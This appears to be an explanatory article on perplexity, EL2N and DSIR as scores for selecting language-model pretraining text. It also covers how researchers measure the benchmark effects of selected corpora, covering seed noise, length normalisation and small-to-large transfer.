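# Perplexity, EL2N and DSIR compared as scores for selecting language-model pretraining text

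## What a data-selection score is and how it is used

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training, on text such as web pages, books and program code. Developers collect far more of this text than they train on, so they have to choose which documents to keep. One way is to give each document a number, called a selection score, and keep or drop the document based on that number. Among such scores, perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, EL2N measures the size of a model's prediction errors on the text, and DSIR measures how closely the text resembles a chosen sample of other text.

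### Pretraining and the loss on one token

Before training starts, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly words and pieces of words. The model takes in the tokens in order and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. The text itself supplies the right answer, since the next token is already there, and nobody has to label anything. The loss on one token is

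loss = −log P(correct token, given all the tokens before it)

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after the words "The capital of France is". With natural logarithms, the loss on that token is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters in steps, each meant to lower the average loss on a batch of text. Perplexity and EL2N both use these token-by-token predictions, from a model that has already had some training.

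### From a web crawl to a raw pool

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds more than 300 billion pages, probably over 100 trillion tokens, and grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month. The best-known open training corpora (C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma, FineWeb) all derive from it, and Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, describe them as competing on filtering.

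The first filters are usually simple rules. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists typical conditions for keeping a document: it has between 50 and 100,000 words, its average word is 3 to 10 characters long, no more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, and it contains no word from a list of obscenities. Such rules take little compute, but they check only surface features of a text. Word lists often remove legal and medical pages, according to work summarised in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) estimates that one standard set of rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in the web text on mathematics, code and science that the company had chosen to train on.

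Deduplication removes repeated text. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing short fingerprints of whole documents. Near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers, need an approximate comparison. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of documents left after each stage. Rule-based filtering cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and removing repeated passages left 9.7 billion. Less than 4% of the documents therefore remained before any quality score was used.

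The raw pool, meaning the full collection from which a score selects, has usually been filtered already. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), who introduced DSIR in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, found that one common filter did no better than random choice on The Pile, a large public corpus. They suggest this is because the makers of The Pile had already applied a filter of the same type. A weak result may therefore mean that the score is poor, or that earlier filtering had already removed much of the text it would reject.

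### Score, retain, train

Albalak and colleagues split every selection method into two parts, a function that assigns each piece of text a value and a mechanism that turns the values into a dataset. The second part is the retention rule. The experiments of Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, show the whole procedure in its plainest form:

1. Join the documents of the raw pool end to end and cut the result into pieces of 2,048 tokens.
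2. Compute a score for each piece with a reference model, a model whose only job is scoring.
3. Keep the pieces whose scores fall in a chosen band, and discard the others.
4. Train a new model from scratch on what remains, and test it.

The final model, which is the model in the last step, need not resemble the reference model in size or training data. Scoring here happens once, before training, though other methods rescore the text as the model learns. The scored unit here is a fixed-length piece of text, which may hold part of a long document or several short ones, while elsewhere it is a whole document.

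The same scores can produce very different corpora, depending on the selection rule. In an invented example, ten documents have scores, and a higher score means more surprising text. At a selection rate of 40%, each rule keeps four documents.

| Document | Score | Top four | Middle four | Bottom four | Chance on first weighted draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie notice, repeated many times | 5 | | | kept | 1% |
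| Software licence | 10 | | | kept | 2% |
| Automatic weather page | 15 | | | kept | 3% |
| Encyclopedia article on a river | 20 | | kept | kept | 4% |
| News report on a local election | 25 | | kept | | 5% |
| Guide to mending a bicycle | 30 | | kept | | 6% |
| Forum thread about taxes | 40 | kept | kept | | 8% |
| Poem in dialect | 55 | kept | | | 11% |
| List of product codes | 100 | kept | | | 20% |
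| Garbled text from a broken file | 200 | kept | | | 40% |

The top and bottom corpora have no document in common. The bottom rule selects mostly boilerplate, the top rule selects a poem, a forum thread and two nearly worthless documents, and the middle rule selects four readable texts. The list was designed to favour the middle rule, and in a cleaner pool the top could hold the best writing. Weighted sampling draws documents one at a time, each with a probability proportional to its score. The garbled file will usually be included, but any document can be, and a second run gives a different corpus. The probability can also be proportional to one divided by the score, which makes the cookie notice the most likely first draw, at about 36%.

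Researchers use different rules to decide which part of a ranking to keep. Marion and colleagues tried the top, middle and bottom of each ranking. Their middle 30%, for example, runs from the 35th to the 65th percentile. *Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) applies two rules to one set of perplexity scores, keeping either everything above the 60th percentile or everything between the 30th and the 70th. "Filtered by perplexity" is therefore an incomplete description of a method unless it also states which part of the ranking was kept.

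Mixed rules are also common. *AutoData* (2026) describes a recipe that fills half the budget with a uniform random sample and picks the rest by a composite score with random noise added. A rule can also set how often a text appears. One example in the Olmo 3 report drops the bottom 40% of documents and includes each document in the top 5% seven times. Xu and colleagues formally distinguish selection, which gives every retained example the same probability and all others zero, from reweighting, which may give each example any probability.

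### What each score measures and what it needs

Perplexity requires only a reference model. It is calculated from the model's average loss per token on a text, and a low value means the text is predictable to the model. Perplexity alone doesn't establish which end of the ranking is better, because fluent prose and boilerplate can both score low. The ranking also depends heavily on the reference model's training data. Albalak and colleagues describe a pipeline that trains a small model on Wikipedia alone and treats low-perplexity paragraphs as good. In that pipeline, perplexity measures similarity to Wikipedia, so the reference model's training data serves as a target.

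EL2N, short for Error L2-Norm, also starts from a model's predictions, but it measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. It comes from image classification, where Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, used it to find labelled images that could be left out of training. They computed the scores from networks only a few passes into training. Keeping only the half of CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs) with the largest errors did not reduce accuracy. Scores averaged over several networks, ten in their experiments, worked better than scores from a single network. For text, Marion and colleagues treated the next token as the label. EL2N therefore requires a partly trained reference model, preferably several, and a high score marks text that the model still gets wrong early in training. This may be because the text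 is instructive or because it is noise.

Data Selection with Importance Resampling (DSIR) needs a target set, a sample of text that the selected corpus should resemble. For general-purpose models, Xie and colleagues used Wikipedia and books. Their version works without a neural network. It counts words and word pairs in the target set and the raw pool, then uses those counts to calculate how much more likely each document is under the target set than under the raw pool. DSIR also specifies how to select documents. It samples them using these likelihood ratios as weights, because the aim is to match the target set's distribution, and taking only the highest scorers could leave the corpus with too little variety.

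In practice, DSIR differs from perplexity and EL2N because it requires someone to choose good text in advance. Marion and colleagues consider it an advantage that perplexity and EL2N do not depend on human judgement about which corpora are good. Their formulas do not require that judgement, but someone still has to choose the reference model and decide which part of the ranking to keep.

### "Quality" and its stand-ins

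Papers on data selection often refer to high-quality text, but the field has no agreed definition of it. Albalak and colleagues acknowledge this and adopt a common usage, which is text that people wrote and probably edited, such as encyclopedia articles, books, patents and journal papers. Xu and colleagues instead call an example high-quality for a given training run if using part of the training budget on it improves the result the developer wants, starting from the model's current state. The same page can therefore be valuable to one model and useless to another. This definition suits data selection better, but nobody can train a model to test each of several billion documents, so every practical score measures a substitute for quality, such as low surprise, large error or likeness to Wikipedia.

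The main alternative to the three scores is the quality classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to predict whether a document is good training text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which a small trusted collection supplies the good examples and ordinary web text supplies the bad ones. The classifier then scores every document, and the developer keeps the top fraction. Other classifiers learn from ratings by a language model. For example, the FineWeb-Edu classifier predicts how educational a page is.

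A classifier is also a stand-in, and its failures are well documented. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its educational score enough to pass the filter. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports nonsensical text to which a classifier gave a 100% probability of being high-quality. Classifiers also disagree with people. Reflection AI tested two popular ones on a small set of deliberately awkward pages that its staff had sorted into good and bad, and measured the chance that each classifier ranked a good page above a bad one. Guessing would score 0.5. The classifier from DCLM, an open data-filtering project, scored 0.65, and FineWeb-Edu's scored 0.52. Reflection AI's own classifier scored 0.91, partly because it shares the company's idea of quality. Much stronger evidence for it is that it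 also did best when the company trained models on the text each classifier favoured.

### Less text, or better text

Suppose a team keeps 30% of its raw pool and reports that selection worked. This could mean that the final model matches one trained on the whole pool, or that it beats a random control, a model trained on the same number of tokens drawn at random from the pool. Studies often conflate these claims, but either can be true without the other.

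If the pool is repetitive enough, a random 30% will match the whole pool too, and then the score has contributed nothing. A well-chosen 30% that beats a random 30% can still lose to the full pool, because the final model has to repeat the smaller set many more times to fill the same token budget (the number of tokens it trains on, counting repeats). Marion and colleagues trained their smaller models on 33 billion tokens, about 4.4 passes over their full pool. On 30% of the pool, the same budget comes to nearly fifteen passes. They trained baselines on both the full pool and random subsets, so their results can test both claims.

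Whether the first claim holds also depends on how much computing power goes into training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares unfiltered Common Crawl text with several filtered versions, one of which keeps only 2.1% of the tokens. The unfiltered pool gives the worst loss when compute is low, but the best when there is enough compute for a large model and a long training run. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) bears on the second claim. It trains models with 350 million parameters on a budget of 100 billion tokens of German. When tested after further training on instructions, the models trained on filtered and repeated text gave better answers than those trained on random text. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the full pool at high compute and the second concerns a random sample at a fixed budget.

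A third comparison separates the effect of choosing text from the effect of repeating it. Reflection AI kept the best-scoring 45% of its English web text, then either sampled it evenly or repeated the higher-scoring documents more often. Uneven repetition made training roughly 10% more compute-efficient than even sampling. If the only baseline had been a random sample of the whole pool, this gain would have been mistaken for an effect of selection.

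## How the effect of a selected corpus on benchmarks is measured

Researchers compare selected corpora by training a model on each one and giving all the models the same tests. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the model's architecture and size, the token budget and the training recipe. The recipe includes settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.
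2. Train one model from scratch on each corpus, including the random control. An existing model would bring along the effects of text it had already seen.
3. Test every model on the same tasks, with the same prompts and the same marking.
4. Repeat the training and testing with other random seeds. The seed is a number that determines the model's initial parameters and the order of the training text.

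In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how 25 corpora affect benchmark results, among them C4, FineWeb-Edu and several filtered versions of DCLM. For each corpus, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per size. Training these 1,050 models took about 820,000 hours on H100 processors, even though only the largest models ran to the end with all three seeds. Few groups have that much computing time. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) ran each experiment twice when they tested selection by perplexity in *Perplexed by Perplexity*.

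The best training recipe depends on the text, so comparing corpora under a single recipe can rank them wrongly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it, at two similar learning rates. DCLM did better at the lower rate, both in loss on held-out text and on five benchmarks, but the deduplicated version did better on both measures at the higher rate. They used three seeds, so repeating the runs does not protect against this error. They propose training the small test models at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, ranking these models by held-out loss gave a correlation above 0.95 with the same ranking for billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset.

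### Marking a multiple-choice question

A newly pretrained model only continues text, and its free-form answers are often hard to grade automatically. Likelihood scoring avoids this problem by appending each possible answer to the question and picking the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the method of lm-evaluation-harness, a common testing program.

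A benchmark might include the question "Which gas do plants take in to make sugar?" In few-shot evaluation, the prompt begins with a few other questions and their correct answers, which show the model the format without changing its parameters. In zero-shot evaluation, the prompt contains no solved examples. In both cases, the evaluation program then measures the probability the model gives each answer as the next piece of text.

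| Answer | Probability | Total loss | Characters | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carbon dioxide | 0.18 | 1.71 | 14 | 0.12 |
| oxygen | 0.25 | 1.39 | 6 | 0.23 |
| nitrogen | 0.10 | 2.30 | 8 | 0.29 |
| helium | 0.02 | 3.91 | 6 | 0.65 |

Oxygen has the lowest total loss, so it counts as the model's answer, and the item is marked wrong. Total loss puts long answers at a disadvantage because every extra token adds to it, so many tests divide the loss by the answer's length. Carbon dioxide has the lowest loss per character, so the same model gets the item right with that correction. OLMES, the set of ten multiple-choice tasks that Magnusson and colleagues used, prescribes a length correction for each task. Two papers that use different corrections can report different accuracies for the same model.

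Accuracy also misses improvements that don't change the model's choice. Suppose a better corpus raises the probability of the correct answer, "carbon dioxide", from 0.18 to 0.22. By total loss, the model still chooses "oxygen" and scores zero. A measure of the probability itself would show the improvement, which matters most for small models that get few items right.

### Guessing and averages

A model that guesses on four-option questions gets a quarter of them right. Ankner and colleagues correct for this on each of their 33 tasks before averaging:

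normalised accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance accuracy on a four-option task is 0.25, so a raw accuracy of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20, and a raw accuracy of 0.25 becomes zero. On a two-option task, a model needs a raw accuracy of 0.60 to reach the same 0.20. A one-point difference in raw accuracy becomes 1.33 normalised points on a four-option task and 2 on a two-option task, so a two-point gain on the normalised scale is a smaller improvement than a two-point gain in raw accuracy.

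Averaging over tasks can conceal losses. Ankner and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on Dolma and on the half of it with middling perplexity. The average rose by 0.59 points, but the five categories behind it moved in different directions:

| Category | Whole pool | Selected half | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 23.56 | 24.19 | +0.63 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 14.29 | 16.48 | +2.19 |
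| Language understanding | 39.57 | 41.80 | +2.23 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 4.40 | 3.30 | −1.10 |
| Reading comprehension | 14.20 | 13.19 | −1.01 |
| Average | 19.20 | 19.79 | +0.59 |

A developer who cares about arithmetic or reading might reasonably prefer the unselected corpus. The mix of tasks in a test suite can also determine which corpus scores best. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a 3.36-billion-parameter model trained on the older C4 beat models trained on DCLM and FineWeb-Edu at HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The model trained on FineWeb-Edu did best on the science questions of ARC and SciQ.

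### Three yardsticks that can disagree

Papers on data selection evaluate the final model by its perplexity on held-out text, its accuracy after fine-tuning, or its few-shot or zero-shot accuracy.

Perplexity on held-out text is the easiest measure to compute. It needs no questions or prompts, and it changes smoothly during training. Ankner and colleagues note that earlier work on perplexity-based selection used it as a stand-in for benchmark performance. They measured both for models with a billion parameters and found that selection worsened perplexity but improved benchmark accuracy.

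| Training text | Test perplexity (lower is better) | Average normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, unselected | 7.83 | 13.73 |
| The Pile, selected | 8.51 | 15.62 |
| Dolma, unselected | 13.53 | 13.84 |
| Dolma, selected | 14.33 | 15.35 |

The held-out text came from the unselected pool, which gives an advantage to the model trained without selection. Suppose half of a pool is boilerplate and half is prose, and selection keeps only the prose. A model trained on everything might have a loss of 1.5 on boilerplate and 2.6 on prose, while a model trained only on the prose might have 2.1 and 2.4. The second model is better on prose, but its average loss on a random sample of the pool is 2.25, compared with 2.05 for the first model, and its perplexity is 9.5, compared with 7.8. It scores worse overall because it hasn't learned the boilerplate that selection was meant to remove. Held-out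 text from the selected corpus would have the opposite bias.

Held-out loss does not settle which of two corpora is better for a benchmark, even when the held-out text comes from neither corpus. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted benchmark accuracy against held-out loss for models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another open corpus. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, RedPajama looked better when the held-out text came from C4, but C4 looked better when it was program code. They also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy improved predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them.

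Fine-tuning tests take longer because the researcher first trains the pretrained model further on labelled examples of a task, then measures its accuracy on new examples. The usual benchmark is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), whose nine tasks include deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Xie and colleagues tested DSIR this way. Fine-tuning suits models too small to answer from a prompt, but the extra training may teach the model some of what the pretraining text lacked, and it adds randomness. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports scores on tasks from GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE for three fixed models, each fine-tuned with two random seeds. Changing only the seed moved the scores by about 0.4 to 0.6 points and reversed the ranking of the two closest models.

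Scores before and after fine-tuning can also rank models differently. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.99 on HellaSwag. On MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, it is −0.34 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.53 for models with 1 billion. A gain on GLUE is therefore weak evidence of a few-shot gain, particularly in small models.

Few-shot and zero-shot accuracy come closest to measuring what the pretrained model itself can do, so they are probably the best of the three for comparing corpora, although they are noisy.

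### How much scores vary by chance

Two models trained on the same corpus with different seeds get different benchmark scores. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that chance alone can change accuracy by 2 to 4 points for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Gains of about 2 points at this scale often come from the seed. For models of about a billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues also report a standard deviation between runs of up to 2 points on most tasks for some of their corpora.

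An average over many tasks is steadier than a single task's score because errors on separate tasks partly cancel. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports task averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for a 3-billion-parameter baseline trained with three seeds. Compared seed by seed, a short first phase of training on artificial bracket sequences raised the average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the gain varied less than the baseline did. However, both models in each pair then trained on the same text. Models trained on different corpora can share only their initial parameters, so pairing them will probably remove less noise.

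Scores also vary between checkpoints (saved copies) of a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models on the harder ARC questions, and accuracy ranged over 1.7 points. They also trained ten models that differed only in their initial parameters and ten that differed only in the order of the text. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of one run. A team that can train only one model per corpus can therefore estimate the noise from its last checkpoints and reduce it a little by averaging those checkpoints' scores.

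The error bar that papers usually report covers the chance choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs with different seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the error from question choice at plus or minus 3.4 points for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Variation between training runs was roughly twice as large, but these were fine-tuning runs, so the ratio may not carry over to pretraining.

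### Which small-scale results hold for larger models

Researchers usually test corpora on small models in the hope that the ranking will hold for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues checked this with decision accuracy, the share of pairs of corpora in which the same corpus gives better results at both sizes. Random guessing would score 50%. The better corpus was the same for models with 150 million parameters and billion-parameter models in about 80% of the 300 pairs formed from 25 corpora. Eight methods that fit a curve to results from several small sizes and extrapolate to the larger size were no more accurate for the same compute.

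Decision accuracy depends heavily on the benchmark. Heineman and colleagues explain much of this variation with two quantities, signal and noise. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores on a benchmark, and noise is the standard deviation of the score over the last checkpoints of a run. Each is divided by the average score. When the ratio of signal to noise is high, the differences between corpora are larger than chance variation. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal alone and noise alone predicted it poorly.

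They also replaced accuracy with bits per byte, the model's loss on the text of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratio for accuracy in models with a billion parameters, and how often models with 150 million parameters ranked a pair of corpora correctly.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Pairs correct, by accuracy | Pairs correct, by bits per byte |
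|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 5.5 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

At 150 million parameters, accuracy on GSM8K and SocialIQA was hardly better than chance for choosing between corpora. The last column shows that rankings by bits per byte are stable between small and large models, but not that they predict accuracy, because Heineman and colleagues define it by ranking both sizes with the same measure. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether the probability small models assign to the correct answer predicts the accuracy of large ones. Using this probability raised decision accuracy from near chance to 80% on two programming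 benchmarks but failed on two mathematics benchmarks.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used even smaller models. They ran these over worked solutions written by a much larger model and counted how often the next token was among the small model's five most likely guesses, giving more weight to common tokens. This measure ranked more than 85% of the pairs of corpora correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to train the large model. It was the best of 80 measures they tried on these 25 corpora, so it may do less well on new ones.

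Some papers instead report the correlation between small and large models' scores, which can be more reassuring than it should be. In the DataDecide results, the scores of 530-million-parameter models correlate at 0.977 with those of billion-parameter models. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculated that, in the worst case, scores with this same correlation could still pick the worst corpus on every task. This is possible because a correlation pooled over tasks is also raised when the same tasks are easy or hard for both small and large models, which does not help in choosing a corpus.

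### When a one-point difference counts

A simple test compares the difference with the variation between seeds. If s is the standard deviation between runs on the same corpus, and n is the number of runs per corpus, a difference between two corpora is unlikely to be chance when it exceeds

2 × s × √(2/n)

| Standard deviation between runs | 1 run per corpus | 3 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
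| 1 point | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 points | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

*ReScraper* (2026), an example of the top row, compares text from two web-cleaning methods by training a 400-million-parameter model on each with five seeds. The combined benchmark scores average 15.4 and 14.2, with standard deviations of just under 0.4. The difference of 1.2 points is well above the threshold of 0.5, and every run on the better corpus beat every run on the other. If the runs by Ankner and colleagues had the same standard deviation, the threshold for their two runs per corpus would be 0.8. Their gain of 0.59 on Dolma would be below it, and the gains of 1.5 to 2 points in their other three comparisons would be above it.

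The threshold should be higher when s is estimated from only a few runs. With three runs per corpus, 2.8 is a safer multiplier than 2. The threshold should also be higher when a paper reports the best of many selection rules, since the top result is usually partly due to chance. Passing the test rules out only the seed as an explanation for the gain, so the gain should also hold at a different learning rate.

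By this rule, if the standard deviation is about 0.4 points, a one-point gain in an average over many tasks is believable with three or more seeds per corpus but inconclusive with one. On a single task with a standard deviation of 2 points, establishing a gain of that size would take about 32 seeds per corpus.

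## Perplexity under a reference model

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token on a text. With logarithms to base 2 the loss is in bits, and

perplexity = 2^(average loss per token, in bits)

Suppose a reference model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. The losses are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, which average 7/4, so the perplexity is 2^(7/4), or about 3.36. This means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had to pick among 3.36 equally likely tokens each time. If it gave every correct token a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1. Natural logarithms give the same perplexity if e replaces 2 in the formula. Perplexity rises whenever the average loss rises, so ranking documents by either one gives the same order.

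Scores for very short pages are erratic because one rare token, such as part of an unusual surname or a typing error, can dominate them. If the fourth token had a probability of 1/1,024, it would contribute 10 bits, for a total of 16 bits and a perplexity of 16. In a text of 100 tokens that otherwise average 1.75 bits, the same token raises the perplexity only from 3.36 to 3.56.

Boilerplate scores low because the reference model's training text usually contained many copies of it. If the model gives each token of a cookie notice a probability of 0.95, the notice has a perplexity of 1.05. Repetition within a page also lowers the score. Suppose a page repeats one sentence ten times, and the first copy has an average loss of 5 bits per token, which is a perplexity of 32. A neural model can use the earlier copies in its input to predict the later ones, so their loss might be only 0.2 bits per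 token. The page's average loss is then 0.68 bits per token, and its perplexity is 1.6. *ScalingFilter* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) objects that selection by perplexity favours simple and repetitive text, from which a model learns little.

### Perplexity as likeness to Wikipedia

"Perplexity filtering" refers to two procedures that share little besides the formula. In the older one, the reference model is trained on text that people already trust. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, wanted large collections of clean web text in many languages. They removed repeated paragraphs from a monthly Common Crawl release, identified the language of each page, and scored the page with an n-gram model trained on Wikipedia in that language. The model uses counts of five-token sequences in Wikipedia to estimate the probability of a token from the four before it, and relies on shorter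 sequences when the full one is rare or missing. It can score a whole crawl on ordinary processors. Because it uses only four tokens of context, it gives the tenth copy of a sentence about the same probability as the first, so repetition within a page doesn't lower the perplexity as it does with a neural model.

Wenzek and colleagues sorted the pages of each language by perplexity and cut the list into three equal parts, the head, the middle and the tail. News reports and other well-written pages mostly landed in the head. The tail contained lists of keywords, but also valid text whose vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums, so Wenzek and colleagues did not use the score to remove any pages. Others did remove pages by score, and *CCMatrix* (2019), which searches the same kind of crawl for translated sentences, describes the procedure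 as keeping only documents with low perplexity.

The original evidence for the ranking comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Wenzek and colleagues trained separate word vectors on each third of the English pages and tested them on analogies. Accuracy was 77.9% for the head, 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. In Polish it was 65.3%, 62.8% and 59.9%. These results are reasonable evidence against using the English tail, but weaker evidence against using the middle.

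*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports few-shot results for language models with 2.8 and 4.2 billion parameters, trained on the lowest-perplexity part of two web corpora. Selection seemed to help both models on OSCAR, the noisier corpus, but on C4 it helped only the larger one.

Wikipedia may also be a poor choice of trusted text. *Rethinking KenLM* (2024) compares n-gram models by recall, the share of wanted documents that a filter finds. A model trained on a different collection of good text had clearly higher recall than one trained on Wikipedia. Combining it with a model trained on bad text raised recall further, to 9.76% above fastText, a small and fast classifier, at one cut-off and 2.50% above it at another. Combining it with the Wikipedia model instead made it worse. Recall depends on which documents the researchers count as wanted, so these figures don't establish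 that a language model trained on the selected text would improve.

### Perplexity as difficulty within the pool

In the newer procedure, developers train the reference model on a random sample of the pool they want to filter. Ankner and colleagues describe the resulting score as closer to an estimate of difficulty, and a low score no longer indicates that a text resembles a trusted source. Developers therefore have to determine by experiment which range of scores to keep.

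Ankner and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Split the pool at random into one part for the reference model and another for the final model. This prevents the reference model from scoring text on which it has trained.
2. Train a reference model with 125 million parameters on 26 billion tokens from its part.
3. Compute its perplexity on every piece of text in the other part.
4. Keep the pieces with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity.
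5. Train a final model with 1 or 3 billion parameters on the selected text, using about 20 tokens per parameter.

The reference model is much smaller than the final models, which keeps scoring affordable. (Marion and colleagues had earlier varied both its size and its training data.)

They applied this to two very different corpora. The Pile has 22 sources, including court opinions, scientific papers and program code, and only 15.61% of it comes from general web scrapes. Dolma has seven sources, and 81.31% of it comes from Common Crawl. The table gives the average normalised accuracy of billion-parameter models on the 33 tasks, with two runs per setting.

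| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | **15.35** |
| Highest-perplexity half | **15.62** | 14.52 |

The selection rule that works best on Dolma gives no benefit on the Pile. Keeping the lowest-perplexity half is the worst choice on both corpora, and on the Pile it lowers performance by more than four points. The Wikipedia method's rule of keeping low-perplexity text would therefore have made both models worse.

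The amount of text kept mattered less than the perplexity range. Ankner and colleagues tried selection rates of 25%, 50% and 75%, using the best range for each corpus. The average scores were 15.74, 15.62 and 14.28 on the Pile, and 14.85, 15.35 and 14.82 on Dolma, all above the results without selection.

Each smaller selection from the Pile is a subset of the larger one, so the figures roughly show where the gain arises. Discarding the lowest quarter of the ranking adds 0.55 points, discarding the next quarter adds another 1.34, and discarding the third adds 0.12. The individual steps are uncertain, with two runs per setting. Still, the largest gain comes from discarding the second quarter, whereas it should come from discarding the first, most predictable quarter if boilerplate were the main problem.

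The right range may also depend on the task. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares the perplexity of code samples with an estimate of how much each sample helps on a benchmark. On several tasks, samples with middling perplexity had the lowest estimated benefit, contrary to the middle rule. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the estimated benefit rose steadily with perplexity. On DS-1000, a data-science benchmark, it rose and then slowly declined. The differences were tiny on every task, so perplexity poorly predicted which code samples were useful.

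### Gains and losses at two model sizes

Ankner and colleagues chose the rules with billion-parameter models, then used them unchanged for models with 3 billion parameters. The table shows the change in normalised accuracy relative to training on the unselected corpus. The last row shows how many times fewer training steps the model needed to reach the baseline's final accuracy.

| | Pile, 1B | Pile, 3B | Dolma, 1B | Dolma, 3B |
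|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | +2.67 | +3.98 | +1.50 | +0.63 |
| Common-sense reasoning | +2.44 | +3.15 | +0.71 | +2.19 |
| Language understanding | +5.09 | +4.24 | +3.01 | +2.23 |
| Symbolic problem solving | −0.17 | −1.97 | −0.14 | −1.10 |
| Reading comprehension | −0.53 | +0.79 | +2.46 | −1.01 |
| Average | +1.89 | +2.04 | +1.51 | +0.59 |
| Reduction in steps | 1.31× | 1.45× | 1.29× | 1.14× |

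The larger models are a fairer test because the smaller models' gains come from the same sweep that picked the winning rule, and so probably include some luck. In the larger models, the gain does not shrink on the Pile, but on Dolma it falls to 0.59 points, which may be due to chance. The estimates have also changed between versions of the work. An abstract by Ankner and colleagues reports a gain of up to 1.35 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and a reduction in steps by a factor of up to 1.36.

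It's unclear whether gains on web text generally shrink as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which tests filters other than perplexity, finds that unfiltered text starts to give a lower loss than filtered text earlier in training for larger models. The Dolma result fits that pattern, and the gain there also shrank when the billion-parameter model trained for longer. On C4, however, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* finds that only the larger model benefited.

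Scores on symbolic problem solving, which includes arithmetic, simple algorithms and matching brackets, fell in all four comparisons. The falls were negligible at 1 billion parameters. At 3 billion, selection cut the baseline score by two fifths on the Pile (from 4.88 to 2.91) and by a quarter on Dolma. The smaller models' baseline scores were only about 3.5, so they had less room to fall.

### Why the best half differs between the Pile and Dolma

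Ankner and colleagues plotted the distribution of log perplexity for each corpus. Dolma's distribution is symmetrical with a single peak, while the Pile's is lopsided with several. When there is a single peak, the middle half of the distribution is ordinary text for that corpus, and the unusual text is at the two ends. Several peaks suggest that the corpus contains distinct kinds of text with different typical perplexities. If so, a perplexity cutoff can separate one kind from another.

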